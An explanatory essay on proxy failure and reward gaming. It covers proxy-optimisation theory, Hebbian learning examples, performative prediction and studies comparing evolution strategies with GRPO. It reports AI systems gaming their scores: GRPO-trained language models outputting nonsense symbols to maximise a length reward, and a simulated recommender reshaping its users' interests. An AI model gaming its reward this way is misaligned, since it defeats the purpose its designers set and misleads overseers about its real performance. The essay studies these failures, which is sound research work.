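A system that learns by local rules could meet the definition, which doesn't refer to a loss, a gradient or even learning. Skalse and colleagues use "optimisation" to mean any search that tends to move towards policies with higher proxy reward, and they make no assumptions about the path it takes. The definition does require a true reward function that assigns a number to every policy. People can supply one for a fire alarm, at least roughly, but a theorist has to choose one for a brain or an opossum.

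### When maximising a proxy does harm

A hackable proxy can still be worth maximising. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Neth asks when maximising a proxy leads to bad outcomes, using a model that Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell introduced in 2020. In the model, the state of the world is a list of features, such as happiness and beauty. True utility depends on all of them, while the proxy depends on only some. Every feature uses some of a limited supply of resources and has a lowest possible value.

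In Neth's main example, happiness is x and beauty is y. Neither can fall below 0, and the resource limit is

2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20

True utility is the sum of happiness and beauty. In the best possible state, both are about 3.32, for a total of 6.64. Beauty is hard to measure, so the proxy is happiness alone. Maximising it leads to happiness of about 4.25 and no beauty. True utility therefore falls from 6 to about 4.25 if happiness and beauty both start at 3, but rises from 4 to about 4.25 if both start at 2.

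Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that every feature missing from the proxy ends up at its lowest possible value. If a missing feature were still above its minimum, reducing it would free resources for a feature that the proxy counts, which could raise the proxy further. The proof assumes that each feature uses resources. A missing feature that came with the measured one and used no extra resources would not be pushed to its minimum.

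Losing the missing features isn't always harmful, as the second starting point shows. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell gave a mathematical condition under which maximising a proxy can make things as bad as you like, provided that some missing feature can fall far enough. Neth objects that the feature may not be able to fall that far in the real world. Neth also objects that the condition rules out any utility function with a limit on how bad things can get, although proxies can clearly fail even with such a limit.

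Neth proposes two conditions instead:

- **Minimal Balance.** In every state with the highest possible true utility, at least one missing feature is above its minimum. Maximising the proxy then never achieves the best outcome.
- **Actual Balance.** At the start, some missing feature is above its minimum, and every possible state in which that feature is at its minimum is worse than the start. Maximising the proxy then eventually leaves things worse than they were.

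Minimal Balance holds in the example whatever the starting point. Actual Balance holds at (3, 3) but not at (2, 2), because a world with no beauty can reach 4.25, which is less than 6 but more than 4.

Actual Balance comes close to assuming its conclusion. Given that the missing feature will fall to its minimum, the condition is just that this would be worse than the present. But it does turn a vague worry about proxies into a question people can try to answer, which is whether the measure omits anything they couldn't accept losing completely.

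The model can also be used to calculate the value of better measurement. Maximising happiness alone yields about 2.4 units less utility than the best possible, so finding out the true utility function and maximising it instead would be worthwhile if doing so used up less than 2.4 units.

The result makes no assumption about how the system moves, so it applies to natural selection as well as to gradient descent. But it does require the process to converge on the proxy's highest value, so it doesn't cover a learning rule that circles forever. It also doesn't show how soon the harm begins. Neth's most practical remedy is to stop optimising as soon as things start to get worse, then look for a better proxy. This works only if someone can tell when that happens, which may be difficult for the same reasons that made a proxy necessary.

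### Parasites in Tierra

Tierra is a good test of the selection view because it has selection but no designed fitness function. The ecologist Thomas Ray created it around 1990 as a block of computer memory filled with short programs that copy themselves, sometimes with errors. Ray wrote the first program, named 0080aaa, by hand, and it is 80 instructions long. When the memory fills up, the system deletes programs, generally the oldest first. Tierra doesn't score programs, but those that leave more copies become more common.

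Ray describes a program called 0045aaa, which has only 45 instructions and lacks the code for copying, so it can't reproduce alone. Tierra prevents programs from writing to each other's memory but lets them run the code they find there. To copy itself, a program searches for a pattern of instructions that marks the start of the copying code. 0045aaa doesn't contain this pattern, but if a copy of 0080aaa is close enough, usually within 200 to 400 instructions, 0045aaa finds the pattern there and uses its neighbour's code to reproduce. Parasites like this typically appear within the first few million instructions of a run.

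This doesn't clearly count as gaming, because Tierra has exploitation and selection but no proxy that could fail. It is hard to say whose aim the parasites defeated. Ray wanted to see evolution produce new forms, and the parasites were new forms. The parasites harm the host programs by competing with them for memory, but the hosts don't reward or select them by any measure, so the hosts aren't regulators. The system deletes old programs, but survival in it doesn't approximate some further goal.

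Suppose a researcher wants programs that can reproduce unaided and saves whichever type is most common at the end of a run. The number of copies is then a proxy for self-sufficiency. If 0045aaa is the most common type, it has gamed the test, even though everything that happened in memory up to that point is the same as it would have been without the researcher.

### Whose goal has failed?

Haig (2024), in *Subjective and objective corruption of intuition and rational choice*, draws a similar distinction for nature as a whole. Natural selection and markets aren't agents with intentions, and fitness is not a proxy for anything else. A mother can rely on a misleading signal, but it makes no sense to say natural selection itself has used the wrong measure. Haig is not hostile to the theory, and helped develop the account of pregnancy hormones that John and colleagues use.

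Bartlett (2024), in *An updated perspective on teleonomy*, is more critical, objecting that John and colleagues give no method for identifying a system's purpose, so investigators risk inventing whatever purpose suits them. Bartlett recommends an existing test, which counts a process as goal-directed if the system must spend energy on it and it helps keep the system going. A mother opossum feeding her young probably has a goal by this test, but the Hebbian alarm has none because its loudness does nothing to keep the alarm going.

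Bartlett also objects to treating natural selection and the selection of actions as the same kind of process. A person can choose a step that is useless now because it will help later, whereas natural selection can't favour a trait for a future benefit.

In an appendix, John and colleagues defend their use of words such as "goal" and "hack". They say that these words are often metaphors, and that avoiding them would make the discussion needlessly laborious. Biologists commonly describe organisms as if they had goals, without claiming that any goal is represented anywhere. Natural selection and learning from reward both amplify some traits or actions because of their consequences, and the theory relies only on that similarity.

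This answers the complaint about selection well, because feedback can favour easy ways of raising a measure whether or not anything involved has foresight. It answers the complaint about purpose less well, because the same events can count as success or failure depending on which goal the theorist picks. John and colleagues accept that calling something proxy failure means attributing a specific goal to the system.

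Burns (2024), in *Proxies, heuristics, and goal alignment*, argues that the underlying problem may be conflicting goals. People judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. This proxy sometimes misleads them, but it doesn't seem to get worse with use. Burns suggests this is because memory has no goals that conflict with those of the person using it, whereas the residents of Hanoi wanted income more than they wanted fewer rats. If so, the remedy is to align the goals of regulators and agents instead of looking for better proxies.

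Conflict clearly made things worse in Hanoi, but it can't be necessary in general, because the neural representations in the addiction case have no goals of their own. A simpler explanation for why mental shortcuts are stable is that John and colleagues' first condition doesn't hold, since memories don't usually gain anything when a person relies on them to judge how common something is.

A failing proxy can also be useful. *On abstract goals' perverse effects on proxies* (Fernández-Dols, 2024) argues that some goals are too abstract or demanding for any measure to capture, and that loose proxies help institutions survive such goals. For example, churches have lasted for many centuries even though religious rites don't reliably make people holy.

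John and colleagues give an example they call "proxy appropriation". Sweetness evolved as a proxy for energy in food. The artificial sweetener aspartame triggers the same receptors about 200 times as strongly as ordinary sugars do, but supplies almost no energy. Taste fails here as a guide to energy, which is why people on diets buy aspartame.

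## Whether a Hebbian learner can be pushed to exploit a proxy

John and colleagues' account of proxy failure begins with feedback that depends on the proxy. A plain Hebbian rule gets no such feedback, so it may seem immune to gaming. In fact the answer depends on what surrounds the rule. The one-neuron fire alarm behaves differently when an outsider changes its inputs, when its own output changes them, when it learns from a score for its results, and when someone selects among many alarms. (The calculations for the alarm are original. They apply the equations of each learning rule and don't come from a published experiment.)

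Suppose the designers want the alarm to follow smoke and ignore heat. They choose Oja's rule, which follows whichever reading varies most, because smoke has a variance of 3 and heat only 1. The rule implicitly raises output variance while the weights have length 1, so the designers are using output variance as a proxy for following smoke.

### When someone else changes the inputs

Let u be the square of the heat weight, w₂². With weights of length 1, u runs from 0 for a pure smoke detector to 1 for a pure heat detector. If heat has variance b, the output variance is 3(1 − u) + bu, and the average motion of Oja's rule becomes

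du/dt = 2u(1 − u)(b − 3)

Only the last factor can change sign, so heat wins whenever b is above 3.

Now an engineer fits a heat sensor twice as sensitive. Readings of 2 and −2 become 4 and −4, which raises b from 1 to 4. An alarm that starts out responding almost only to smoke, with u = 0.01, reaches u = 0.99 after about 4.6 units of time. Its output variance rises from 3.01 to 3.99 as it stops following smoke.

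This fits the broad definition of gaming, because the proxy went up while the aim failed. But the alarm didn't cause the heat to vary more. If anyone exploited the proxy, it was the engineer, or a saboteur who does the same thing on purpose.

A saboteur wouldn't need constant access to the sensor, because only the long-run average of its variance, b, matters. If the variance is normally 1, raising it to 9 half the time gives an average of 5, which is enough to capture the alarm, while raising it to 4 half the time gives only 2.5, which is too low. The designers could block the attack by rescaling both readings to the same variance, but that would also remove the only thing that makes the rule favor smoke.

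### When the output changes the inputs

Put the old sensor back and add a ventilator that reacts to the alarm. The more strongly the alarm responds to heat, the harder the ventilator works and the more the temperature swings, so the variance of the heat reading becomes 1 + 4u. (A real ventilator might also make smoke and heat readings correlated, which this model ignores.) Oja's rule now gives

du/dt = 2u(1 − u)(4u − 2)

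The alarm learns to follow smoke when u is below 0.5 and heat when u is above 0.5. Above 0.5, the more the alarm follows heat, the more the heat varies, so it ends up following a signal that it largely produces itself.

A rule that wanted as much output variance as possible would behave differently. The total output variance, including the ventilator's effect, is 3(1 − u) + (1 + 4u)u, or

V = 3 − 2u + 4u²

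This is 3 for a pure smoke detector and 5 for a pure heat detector, with a low point of 2.75 at u = 0.25. The two rules part company between 0.25 and 0.5:

| u | Heat variance | Output variance | Oja's rule ends at | A rule that climbs V ends at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.40 | 2.84 | smoke (3) | smoke (3) |
| 0.36 | 2.44 | 2.80 | smoke (3) | heat (5) |
| 0.60 | 3.40 | 3.24 | heat (5) | heat (5) |

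The slopes at u = 0.36 explain the difference. If the heat variance stayed at 2.44, raising u would change the output variance at a rate of 2.44 − 3 = −0.56, and Oja's rule follows only this slope. But raising u also makes the heat vary more, which adds 4u = 1.44 and makes the true slope +0.88. Oja's rule has no term for the alarm's effect on its own inputs, so it lowers u, which reduces V.

The rule first lowers the output variance from 2.80 to 2.75, then raises it to 3, so output variance is no longer an implicit objective of the rule. The rule still steadily raises another quantity, 2u² − 2u, but this equals 0 at both ends (u = 0 and u = 1), so it doesn't favour the self-made signal over smoke.

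This is only slightly reassuring, because if the weights start in a random direction, half of all alarms begin above u = 0.5 and lock onto their own signal. A disturbance can also have a permanent effect. In the first case, the alarm would go back to responding to smoke once the engineer put the old sensor back, but with the ventilator it would keep responding to heat if u had already passed 0.5. A Hebbian learner of this kind doesn't seek out ways to change its inputs, but the changes it happens to cause can permanently alter what it responds to.

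### Forecasts that change what they predict

Learners with an explicit loss have the same blind spot. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies models whose predictions affect the data they later receive. For example, a bank that rates an applicant as risky may charge a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

They distinguish two kinds of solution. A model is performatively stable if no other model would have a lower loss on the data that it produces. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest loss when each model faces the data that it would itself produce. For the alarm with the ventilator, take the loss to be minus the output variance. The pure smoke detector and the pure heat detector are both stable, but only the heat detector is optimal. (The definition also admits u = 0.5, where the two readings vary equally, but the slightest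 push moves the alarm away.)

Perdomo and colleagues give an example with a biased coin. A forecaster sees a clue X, which is 1 or −1, and gives the probability of heads as ½ + θX. The true probability is ½ + μX + εθX, so raising the forecast by some amount raises the true probability by ε times that amount. The stable choice of θ is μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal one is μ/(1 − 2ε).

Suppose μ and ε are both 0.2 and X is 1. The stable forecaster predicts a 75% chance of heads, and the coin does land heads 75% of the time. The optimal forecaster predicts 83%, but the true figure is 77%. Its expected squared error is still slightly lower, 0.183 compared with 0.1875, because exaggerating the forecast makes the coin more predictable. The stable forecaster is the better choice if the aim is to tell people the odds.

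Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeatedly retraining a model on the latest data leads to a stable point, as long as the loss is curved enough and the data don't react too strongly to the model. The same holds for repeated gradient descent, with a stricter limit on how strongly the data react. Both methods treat the current data as given, just as Oja's rule does. So using gradients doesn't by itself make a learner exploit its influence on the world, and the lack of gradients isn't what stops the Hebbian alarm from doing so.

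Stable and optimal points lie close together when the feedback is weak, and *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, treats the stable point as a good approximation of the optimal one under certain assumptions. But Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, construct a problem in which retraining converges on the worst possible model. In one version, θ lies between −1 and 1, the data are z = 0.75θ, and the loss is ½θ² − θz. For any fixed z the best θ equals z, so each round of retraining shrinks θ by a quarter, toward 0. With the feedback included, the loss is −¼θ², which is highest at 0 and lowest at −1 and 1.

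A stable point may not exist. Suppose all drivers avoid a road when the forecast chance of a jam is at least ½, and all take it otherwise. A forecast of 1 empties the road, so retraining gives a forecast of 0. That forecast fills the road and causes a jam, so retraining gives 1 again, and the cycle repeats forever. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that such jumps in behavior are common in practice, because people often act only when a prediction crosses a threshold.

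Researchers in this field mostly treat a missed optimum as a defect to fix, which makes sense when the loss measures what people want. When the loss is a flawed proxy, missing the optimum may be the only thing protecting them. At u = 0.36, for example, the alarm stays useful because Oja's rule fails to find the maximum. Miller and colleagues explain that a learner can reach the optimum by anticipating its effects on the data. It can also get there without predicting those effects, by trying different settings and comparing the total results.

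### When the learner gets feedback on its results

Weight perturbation is a simple way to learn from total results. Nudge the weights by a small random amount ξ, run the system, and see how the score S changes. Then move the weights along the nudge if the score rose and against it if the score fell:

Δw = (η/σ²) [S(w + ξ) − S(w)] ξ

Here σ² is the variance of the nudge to each weight. For small nudges, the change in score is about the sum, over the weights, of the slope of S times the nudge. If the nudges to different weights are independent, multiplying by ξ and averaging leaves σ² times the slope for each weight. The average update is therefore η∇S, which points in the direction of steepest ascent, even though the rule doesn't require calculating a gradient or knowing why the score changed.

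Let S be the output variance of the alarm with the ventilator, and let the alarm start at u = 0.36, where its weights are (0.8, 0.6). After the ventilator responds, turning the weights 0.1 radians towards heat raises S from 2.80 to 2.92, while turning them 0.1 radians towards smoke lowers it to 2.75. Both trials push the alarm towards heat, so it keeps increasing V until it reaches u = 1.

This result depends on when the score is taken. If the score is taken before the ventilator responds, the heat variance is still 2.44, and the same two turns give 2.74 and 2.85. Smoke then scores better, and the alarm goes where Oja's rule would have taken it. A learner can exploit an effect on its inputs only if the feedback arrives late enough to include that effect.

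A small change to Hebb's rule gives much the same result. Let the output include some random noise ξ with variance σ², so that y = w·x + ξ, and send every connection a reward R. The update is

Δw = (η/σ²) (R − R̄) ξ x

where R̄ is the usual reward. Where the plain Hebbian rule uses the whole output, this one uses only the unexpected part, multiplied by how much better than usual things went. For example, the alarm with weights (0.2, 0.4) and readings (1, 0.5) has an expected output of 0.4. If noise raises the output to 0.6 and the reward is one unit above average, both weights rise, in proportion to (0.2, 0.1). If the reward is one unit below average, they fall by the same amounts.

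The rule is a version of REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992, and neuroscientists call it reward-modulated Hebbian learning. It is local except for one signal broadcast to all connections, which dopamine might carry in the brain. Bredenberg and Savin describe growing experimental support for this kind of plasticity, although the work of matching the theory to the biology is unfinished.

For a single output, small noise ξ changes the reward by about ξ times the slope of the reward with respect to that output. Multiplying this change by ξ and averaging gives σ² times the slope, so the average update is η times the slope times the input, which is again a gradient step on the reward.

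In a longer episode, each connection sums ξx over all the moments and multiplies the sum by the reward at the end. A random rise in the output at one moment may turn up the ventilator, which changes later heat readings, later outputs and the reward. The average of R times ξ includes all of these indirect effects. Since a weight can affect the world only through the outputs, adding these contributions gives the gradient of the total expected reward.

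If the reward is the average squared output over an episode long enough for the ventilator to respond, the expected reward is V, apart from small effects of the noise. The reward-modulated alarm therefore also moves from u = 0.36 to u = 1 if its weights keep a length of 1. It raises the designers' proxy from 2.80 to 5 by producing its own signal, and it does not respond to smoke. This is a stronger sense of gaming than in the first two cases, because the learner moves towards the exploit as a result of its own behaviour's effect on the score. Even so, this gaming does not require a pursued goal, since nothing in the alarm represents the ventilator or plans to use it.

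The reward in an engineered alarm is an explicit objective, so that case shows nothing about learning without one. But the update works the same way if the broadcast signal comes from a chemical system that nobody designed, as long as some signal about results reaches the weights.

### The dark-room problem

A long-running dispute about the brain concerns this same difference between learning to predict one's inputs and changing them. According to the free-energy principle, developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, living things minimise an upper bound on surprise. Surprise here means how improbable a sensation is under the organism's model of the world. A sensation to which the model gives probability p has a surprise of −log₂ p bits.

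An animal can reduce surprise by improving its model or by acting so that its sensations become easier to predict. So why doesn't it find a dark, quiet room and stay there? *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) discusses this question through a conversation between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher.

The physicist answers that surprise depends on the model as well as on the sensations. Suppose a forest animal's model gives darkness a probability of 1%, while a cave animal's gives it 99%. In the same dark room, the forest animal experiences about 6.6 bits of surprise at each moment and the cave animal about 0.014. So the forest animal should leave and the cave animal should stay, as many real cave animals do.

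The theorist replies that surprise minimisation then fits almost any behaviour. Imagine four robot cameras meant to film football, all built to minimise surprise. There is a pink elephant on the pitch. The first camera models the whole image as blobs and registers no surprise. The second expects textured patterns, so it wanders off and ends up pointed at a tartan flag in a back room. The third tries to bring the pink blob into focus and crashes into a barrier. The fourth, whose model of the world is much like a human's, flees. The second camera has minimised its own surprise but failed to film the football.

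The physicist thinks evolution or a designer would select the camera with the lowest average free energy over time. The philosopher doubts that this is enough, because someone still has to specify the camera's job and the period over which to average.

Sun and Firestone (2020), in *The Dark Room Problem*, revived the objection and wrote that prediction-error minimisation can be "hacked". They point out that hunger doesn't obviously explain why people leave a dark room, because growing steadily hungrier there is quite predictable. Another answer is that people leave because they predict that they won't linger, which Sun and Firestone think is either false or so flexible that it could explain anything.

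Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark (2020) replied in *Controlled Optimism* that organisms hold some optimistic predictions with great confidence, such as that they will have enough glucose, and act to make them true instead of revising them. Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020) replied in *Curious Inferences* that an agent minimising free energy over a long future has to explore, because learning about the world now lets it predict better later. They also point out that models of this kind make testable predictions, for example about eye movements.

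In *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, Sun and Firestone argue that what counts as optimistic depends on what someone wants, so the first reply reintroduces desires under another name. They doubt that anyone would stay in the room even if it had an intravenous drip and a thermostat. They also mention people who predict that they will drink too much and take steps to prevent it, which is hard to reconcile with self-fulfilling predictions. Against the second reply, they ask whether the future means a day, a lifetime or the history of the species.

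The debate continues. In *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior*, a review of the book of that name, Lundh (2026) defends the physicist's answer against the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's recent restatement of the objection. *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind* (2024) also accepts that answer but rejects the talk of optimism, because an agent that seeks out dark rooms would count as optimistic too.

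The physicist's answer refutes the claim that every surprise minimiser must end up in a dark room, but only if learning doesn't override the important predictions. Suppose the forest animal estimates probabilities by counting, and has seen one dark moment in a hundred. After 900 more moments in the dark, its estimate is 901 in 1,000, and each further moment carries only 0.15 bits of surprise. The room has become normal, much as heat did for the alarm that drifted past u = 0.5. The animal needs a source of predictions that experience can't change, and the obvious candidate is evolution, which selects learners from outside.

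### When someone selects the learners

Suppose ten alarms with ventilators all learn by Oja's rule. Five start below u = 0.5 and settle on smoke, with an output variance of 3. The other five start above 0.5 and settle on heat, with an output variance of 5. The owner wants responsive alarms, so each month they overwrite the two alarms with the lowest output variance with copies of two with the highest. After three months, all ten alarms follow heat. Oja's rule still has no term for the ventilator's effect, but the owner's selection depends on total output variance, which includes that effect.

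If every alarm had started at u = 0.36, all ten would have settled on smoke and scored the same, so the owner would have had no basis for choosing among them. Outer selection needs variation, either from different starting weights or from imperfect copying.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, found the same pattern in experiments with small gradient-trained learners. They call an incentive present if some behaviour would improve performance, and hidden if the learner wouldn't pick up that behaviour at more than chance level even with plenty of capacity and training. They worry that a harmless-looking change to the training method could reveal a hidden incentive.

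The tested change was population-based training, a common way to tune learners. It trains many learners side by side and scores them every T steps. It then overwrites the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, including their weights, and randomly alters settings such as the learning rate.

In the first test, a learner predicts two random numbers that each average 0, so guessing 0 for both minimizes the expected squared error at that step. But if it guesses more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly 0 at the next step. A guess just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error now and makes the first number fully predictable at the next step. An ordinary learner cannot connect the guess to this later benefit, because each update concerns only the current error.

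The second test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move. These are the rewards:

| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | ½ | 0 |

Defecting raises the agent's current reward by ½ and lowers its next reward by 1. The researchers set the agent to maximize only its current reward, so it should defect. Cooperating is a warning sign because it means the agent has learned to influence its own future situation.

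The learners passed both tests almost every time without population-based training but often failed with it, although the loss and the rewards hadn't changed. The researchers tried populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 in the dilemma, and failures were more common with large populations and frequent selection.

To find out why, Krueger and colleagues replaced the selection step with an outer layer of REINFORCE that learned from the summed reward of the last T steps. The agents then cooperated only when T was greater than 1. This is consistent with the alarm calculation, because at T = 1 the score is taken before the benefit of cooperating arrives.

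But a short window isn't a complete safeguard, because population-based training produced cooperation even at T = 1. According to the researchers, an agent that cooperates now has usually cooperated at the previous step too, so cooperators are more often in the favourable situation when agents are scored. An agent that switches to defecting gains once, but is then worse off because of its own last move and is likely to be overwritten.

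Even without outer selection, a similar correlation misled Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from past rewards. In 10 of 30 runs, it ended up cooperating most of the time. But the researchers had to arrange the starting conditions to get this result, and when they didn't, it always learned to defect.

They also tried a remedy called context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. The benefit of cooperating then goes to whichever learner arrives next. For the alarms, this would mean moving them between buildings before the ventilators respond. Context swapping brought cooperation down to nearly normal levels in both tests, though small populations with very short intervals still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

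It didn't work in their third experiment, a simulated news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing a topic to users increased their interest in it, and users who disliked what they saw came back less often. The recommender was scored on how accurately it predicted clicks. Over 20 trials, population-based training made it more accurate, but users' interests also changed faster and further, and the mix of users changed faster. Often only one type of user was left after a few hundred steps.

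Any recommender in the simulation will change its audience to some extent, so population-based training has to be compared with ordinary training. Among recommenders with the same accuracy, population-based training caused more change than ordinary training only above about 60% accuracy, and less below that. The result also depended on the mix of users being able to change faster than their interests. The simulation shows that outer selection can reward changing the audience, but it doesn't measure how often real news services do this.

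### Evolved Hebbian rules

In the experiments so far, outer selection acted on learners that already had a loss or reward of their own. Najarro and Risi (2020), in *Meta-Learning through Hebbian Plasticity in Random Networks*, removed that inner score. Their networks start every episode with random weights and change them at each step by

Δw = η(A·oᵢoⱼ + B·oᵢ + C·oⱼ + D)

where oᵢ and oⱼ are the activities at the two ends of the connection. The A term is Hebb's product, and the others let one end's activity, or nothing at all, change the weight. Each connection has its own five numbers, η, A, B, C and D. No reward reaches the network while it is running.

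An evolution strategy uses the reward between episodes to adjust the learning rule's coefficients. This is weight perturbation applied to the learning rule instead of the weights. The researchers add random noise to all the coefficients, run many altered copies, and score each one at the end. They then shift the coefficients by the average of score times noise.

In a car-racing game, the best evolved Hebbian network averaged 872 points over 100 runs, compared with 711 for a network whose fixed weights came from the same evolution strategy. The score added points for each new piece of track and subtracted a small amount for every frame. The Hebbian network started each run with random weights and adjusted them using only its visual input.

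The second task was to make a simulated four-legged robot walk. Evolution used an intact robot and one with a damaged right front leg, and the researchers then tested the result on a robot with a damaged left front leg. The average distances were:

| Robot | Evolved Hebbian rule | Evolved fixed weights |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 1,051 | 1,604 |
| Right front leg damaged | 1,019 | 1,431 |
| Left front leg damaged (new) | 452 | 68 |

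Networks with fixed weights did better than the Hebbian network on the familiar bodies but failed on the unfamiliar one. The Hebbian network needed 30 to 80 steps to turn random weights into useful ones, and it recovered within a few steps after the researchers set a third of its weights to zero. These figures come from the best networks, and performance on the unfamiliar body varied a lot.

While the robot is running, its weights change only through local updates, with no loss or reward. Yet they reliably move towards values that make it walk, and return there after damage, because the score shaped the coefficients of the update rule during evolution. The racing network has 456,640 coefficients for 91,328 changeable connections, so evolution tuned five times as many numbers as it would have by setting those weights directly. *Testing the Genomic Bottleneck Hypothesis in Hebbian Meta-Learning*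 (Palm, Najarro and Risi, 2020) followed this up by examining the idea that a genome has room for far less information than that. Fewer coefficients would presumably leave less room to encode flaws in the score, as well as useful skills, though nobody seems to have tested this.

Najarro and Risi report no gaming, but they weren't looking for it, and their scores measured something close to what they wanted. The robot's score was the distance it travelled along one axis in 1,000 steps. If a bug in the physics simulator had let a twitching robot slide forward, the evolution strategy would have favoured coefficients that produce twitching. The finished network would then have learned to twitch in every new episode, starting from random weights and receiving no reward.

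## Whether search without gradients exploits flawed scores less

In 1994, the computer graphics researcher Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of blocks and scored them on their average speed. Some evolved into tall, stiff towers that fell over, which gave them a good average speed during the short test. Lehman, Clune and colleagues retell the story in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes from people who evolve programs.

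The anecdotes prove that evolution can game a score, but they don't show whether it does so more or less than gradient descent. This is because people mostly retell the surprising cases and rarely compare them with a gradient-trained system working on the same score. Researchers can now make that comparison with language models by keeping the score fixed and changing the search method.

### What an evolution strategy climbs

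An evolution strategy, the method Najarro and Risi used to tune their Hebbian rules, is weight perturbation with a whole population. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, applied it directly to the weights of language models. At each step, N copies of the model get random noise σε, where ε follows a bell curve and σ sets the size. Instead of the copies' raw rewards, the update uses z-scores, Z, which come from subtracting the population's mean reward and dividing by its standard deviation. The original weights θ then change by

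Δθ = (α/N) × the sum of Zε over all copies

Here α is the step size. For example, a model with one weight might have four copies with noise of 1, 0.5, −0.5 and −1 and rewards of 8, 6, 4 and 2. The rewards' z-scores are about 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, so the weight rises by 0.78α.

As with ordinary weight perturbation, the average update follows a gradient, but not quite the gradient of the original score. Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Best Guess*, describe the method's aim as maximising J(θ), the average reward of the perturbed copies. With one weight, a copy lands at position z with a probability density p(z − θ), which is a bell curve of width σ, so

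J(θ) = ∫ R(z) p(z − θ) dz

The weight θ appears only inside the bell curve, whose slope with respect to θ is p(z − θ)(z − θ)/σ². Since z − θ is just σε, the slope of J is

dJ/dθ = average of R(θ + σε) ε / σ

The update estimates this, apart from a scaling factor. The z-scores mainly affect the length of the step. An evolution strategy therefore performs noisy gradient ascent on a blurred version of the score, in which each point's value is the average over its neighbourhood.

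Blurring lowers narrow peaks more than wide ones. Suppose the score has an honest peak of height 1 and width 1, and an exploit peak of height 2 and width 0.1, both shaped like bell curves and far apart. Blurring with σ at 0.3 lowers the honest peak to 0.96 and the exploit to 0.63, so the honest peak is now higher. With σ at 0.05, the exploit is still higher, at 1.79. If the widths are swapped so that the exploit is the wide peak, blurring with σ at 0.3 leaves the exploit at 1.92 and the honest peak at 0.32, which increases the exploit's lead.

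Blurring can also remove a barrier that kept a useful system from reaching the exploit. In the fire alarm with the ventilator, ordinary gradient ascent on output variance finds the exploit only if u, the square of the heat weight, starts above 0.25. If an evolution strategy instead turns the weights by random angles with a standard deviation of 0.3 radians, this threshold falls to about 0.07. With a standard deviation above roughly 0.34 radians, the threshold disappears, and practically every alarm ends up following its own heat signal.

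### Rewarding a model for short answers

Qiu and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with about 7 billion weights, to be concise. The reward was minus the difference in length between the model's answer and the shortest correct one. For "What is the capital of France?" the shortest correct answer is "Paris", so "Tokyo" or any other five characters would also earn the maximum reward. They trained the model on only two prompts, a sum and a question about whether penguins can fly, and tested it on eight others.

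They compared the evolution strategy with GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a common form of reinforcement learning for language models. GRPO samples a group of answers to each prompt and uses gradients to make the better-than-average ones more likely. Engineers often add a penalty for KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of the original model. These are averages over up to four runs per setting:

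| Method | KL penalty | Reward | KL from original | Gaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0 | 0.867 | 0.861 | sometimes |
| GRPO | 0.01 | 0.871 | 1.354 | sometimes |
| GRPO | 0.0167 | 0.911 | 1.591 | none seen |
| GRPO | 0.0464 | 0.881 | 1.384 | none seen |
| Evolution strategy, σ = 0.001 | none | 0.889 | 0.274 | none seen |
| Evolution strategy, σ = 0.0015 | none | 0.919 | 0.813 | none seen |

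When models trained with GRPO gamed the reward, they produced short strings of nonsensical symbols. Models trained with the evolution strategy never did this, although their training included no penalty for moving away from the original model. Their rewards also varied much less between runs.

Qiu and colleagues stress that the evolution strategy avoided gaming the reward while earning about as much as GRPO with penalties of 0 and 0.01, but the GRPO averages leave out the runs that gamed it. Those runs may well have scored higher. On the paper's scale, 1 means a perfect length and 0 means missing it by 2,000 characters. If the scale is linear, a reward of 0.919 means that answers missed the ideal length by about 160 characters on average, while a few random symbols would have scored above 0.99. So the evolution strategy may have avoided the exploit partly because it hadn't raised the score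 that high.

The sample is also small. A method that games the score in a quarter of its runs would still produce eight clean runs in a row about 10% of the time. GRPO stopped gaming the score with a penalty of just 0.0167, at a reward of 0.911. The gradient-free method's practical advantage in this test was that it didn't require a search for the right penalty, which Qiu and colleagues say can take a lot of work.

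These results haven't changed since the paper's first version in September 2025. The ICML abstract of *Evolution Strategies at Scale* still lists "reduced susceptibility to reward hacking" among the method's advantages. There doesn't seem to be a direct replication, so the claim rests on one model, one toy reward and the explanation for why it should hold more widely.

### Are exploits narrow?

Qiu and colleagues give two reasons for the difference. GRPO explores by choosing each token at random, so a long answer gives it many chances to produce an odd symbol that happens to raise the score. In the evolution strategy, each copy of the model always chooses its most probable token, and all the randomness is in the weights. They also argue that a hacked solution usually has no good solutions around it, so averaging the score over nearby solutions removes the hack's advantage.

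The argument about neighbours depends on gaming being generally more brittle than honest success, which nobody seems to have measured. One commenter in *Replacing RL w/ Parameter-based Evolutionary Strategies*, an online discussion of the paper, doubts that it is. Gaming differs from honest success in what people intended, and there is no obvious reason why that should make the weights more sensitive to noise. One test suggested in the discussion is to add noise to the weights of a model that has learned to game a reward and see how quickly the reward falls.

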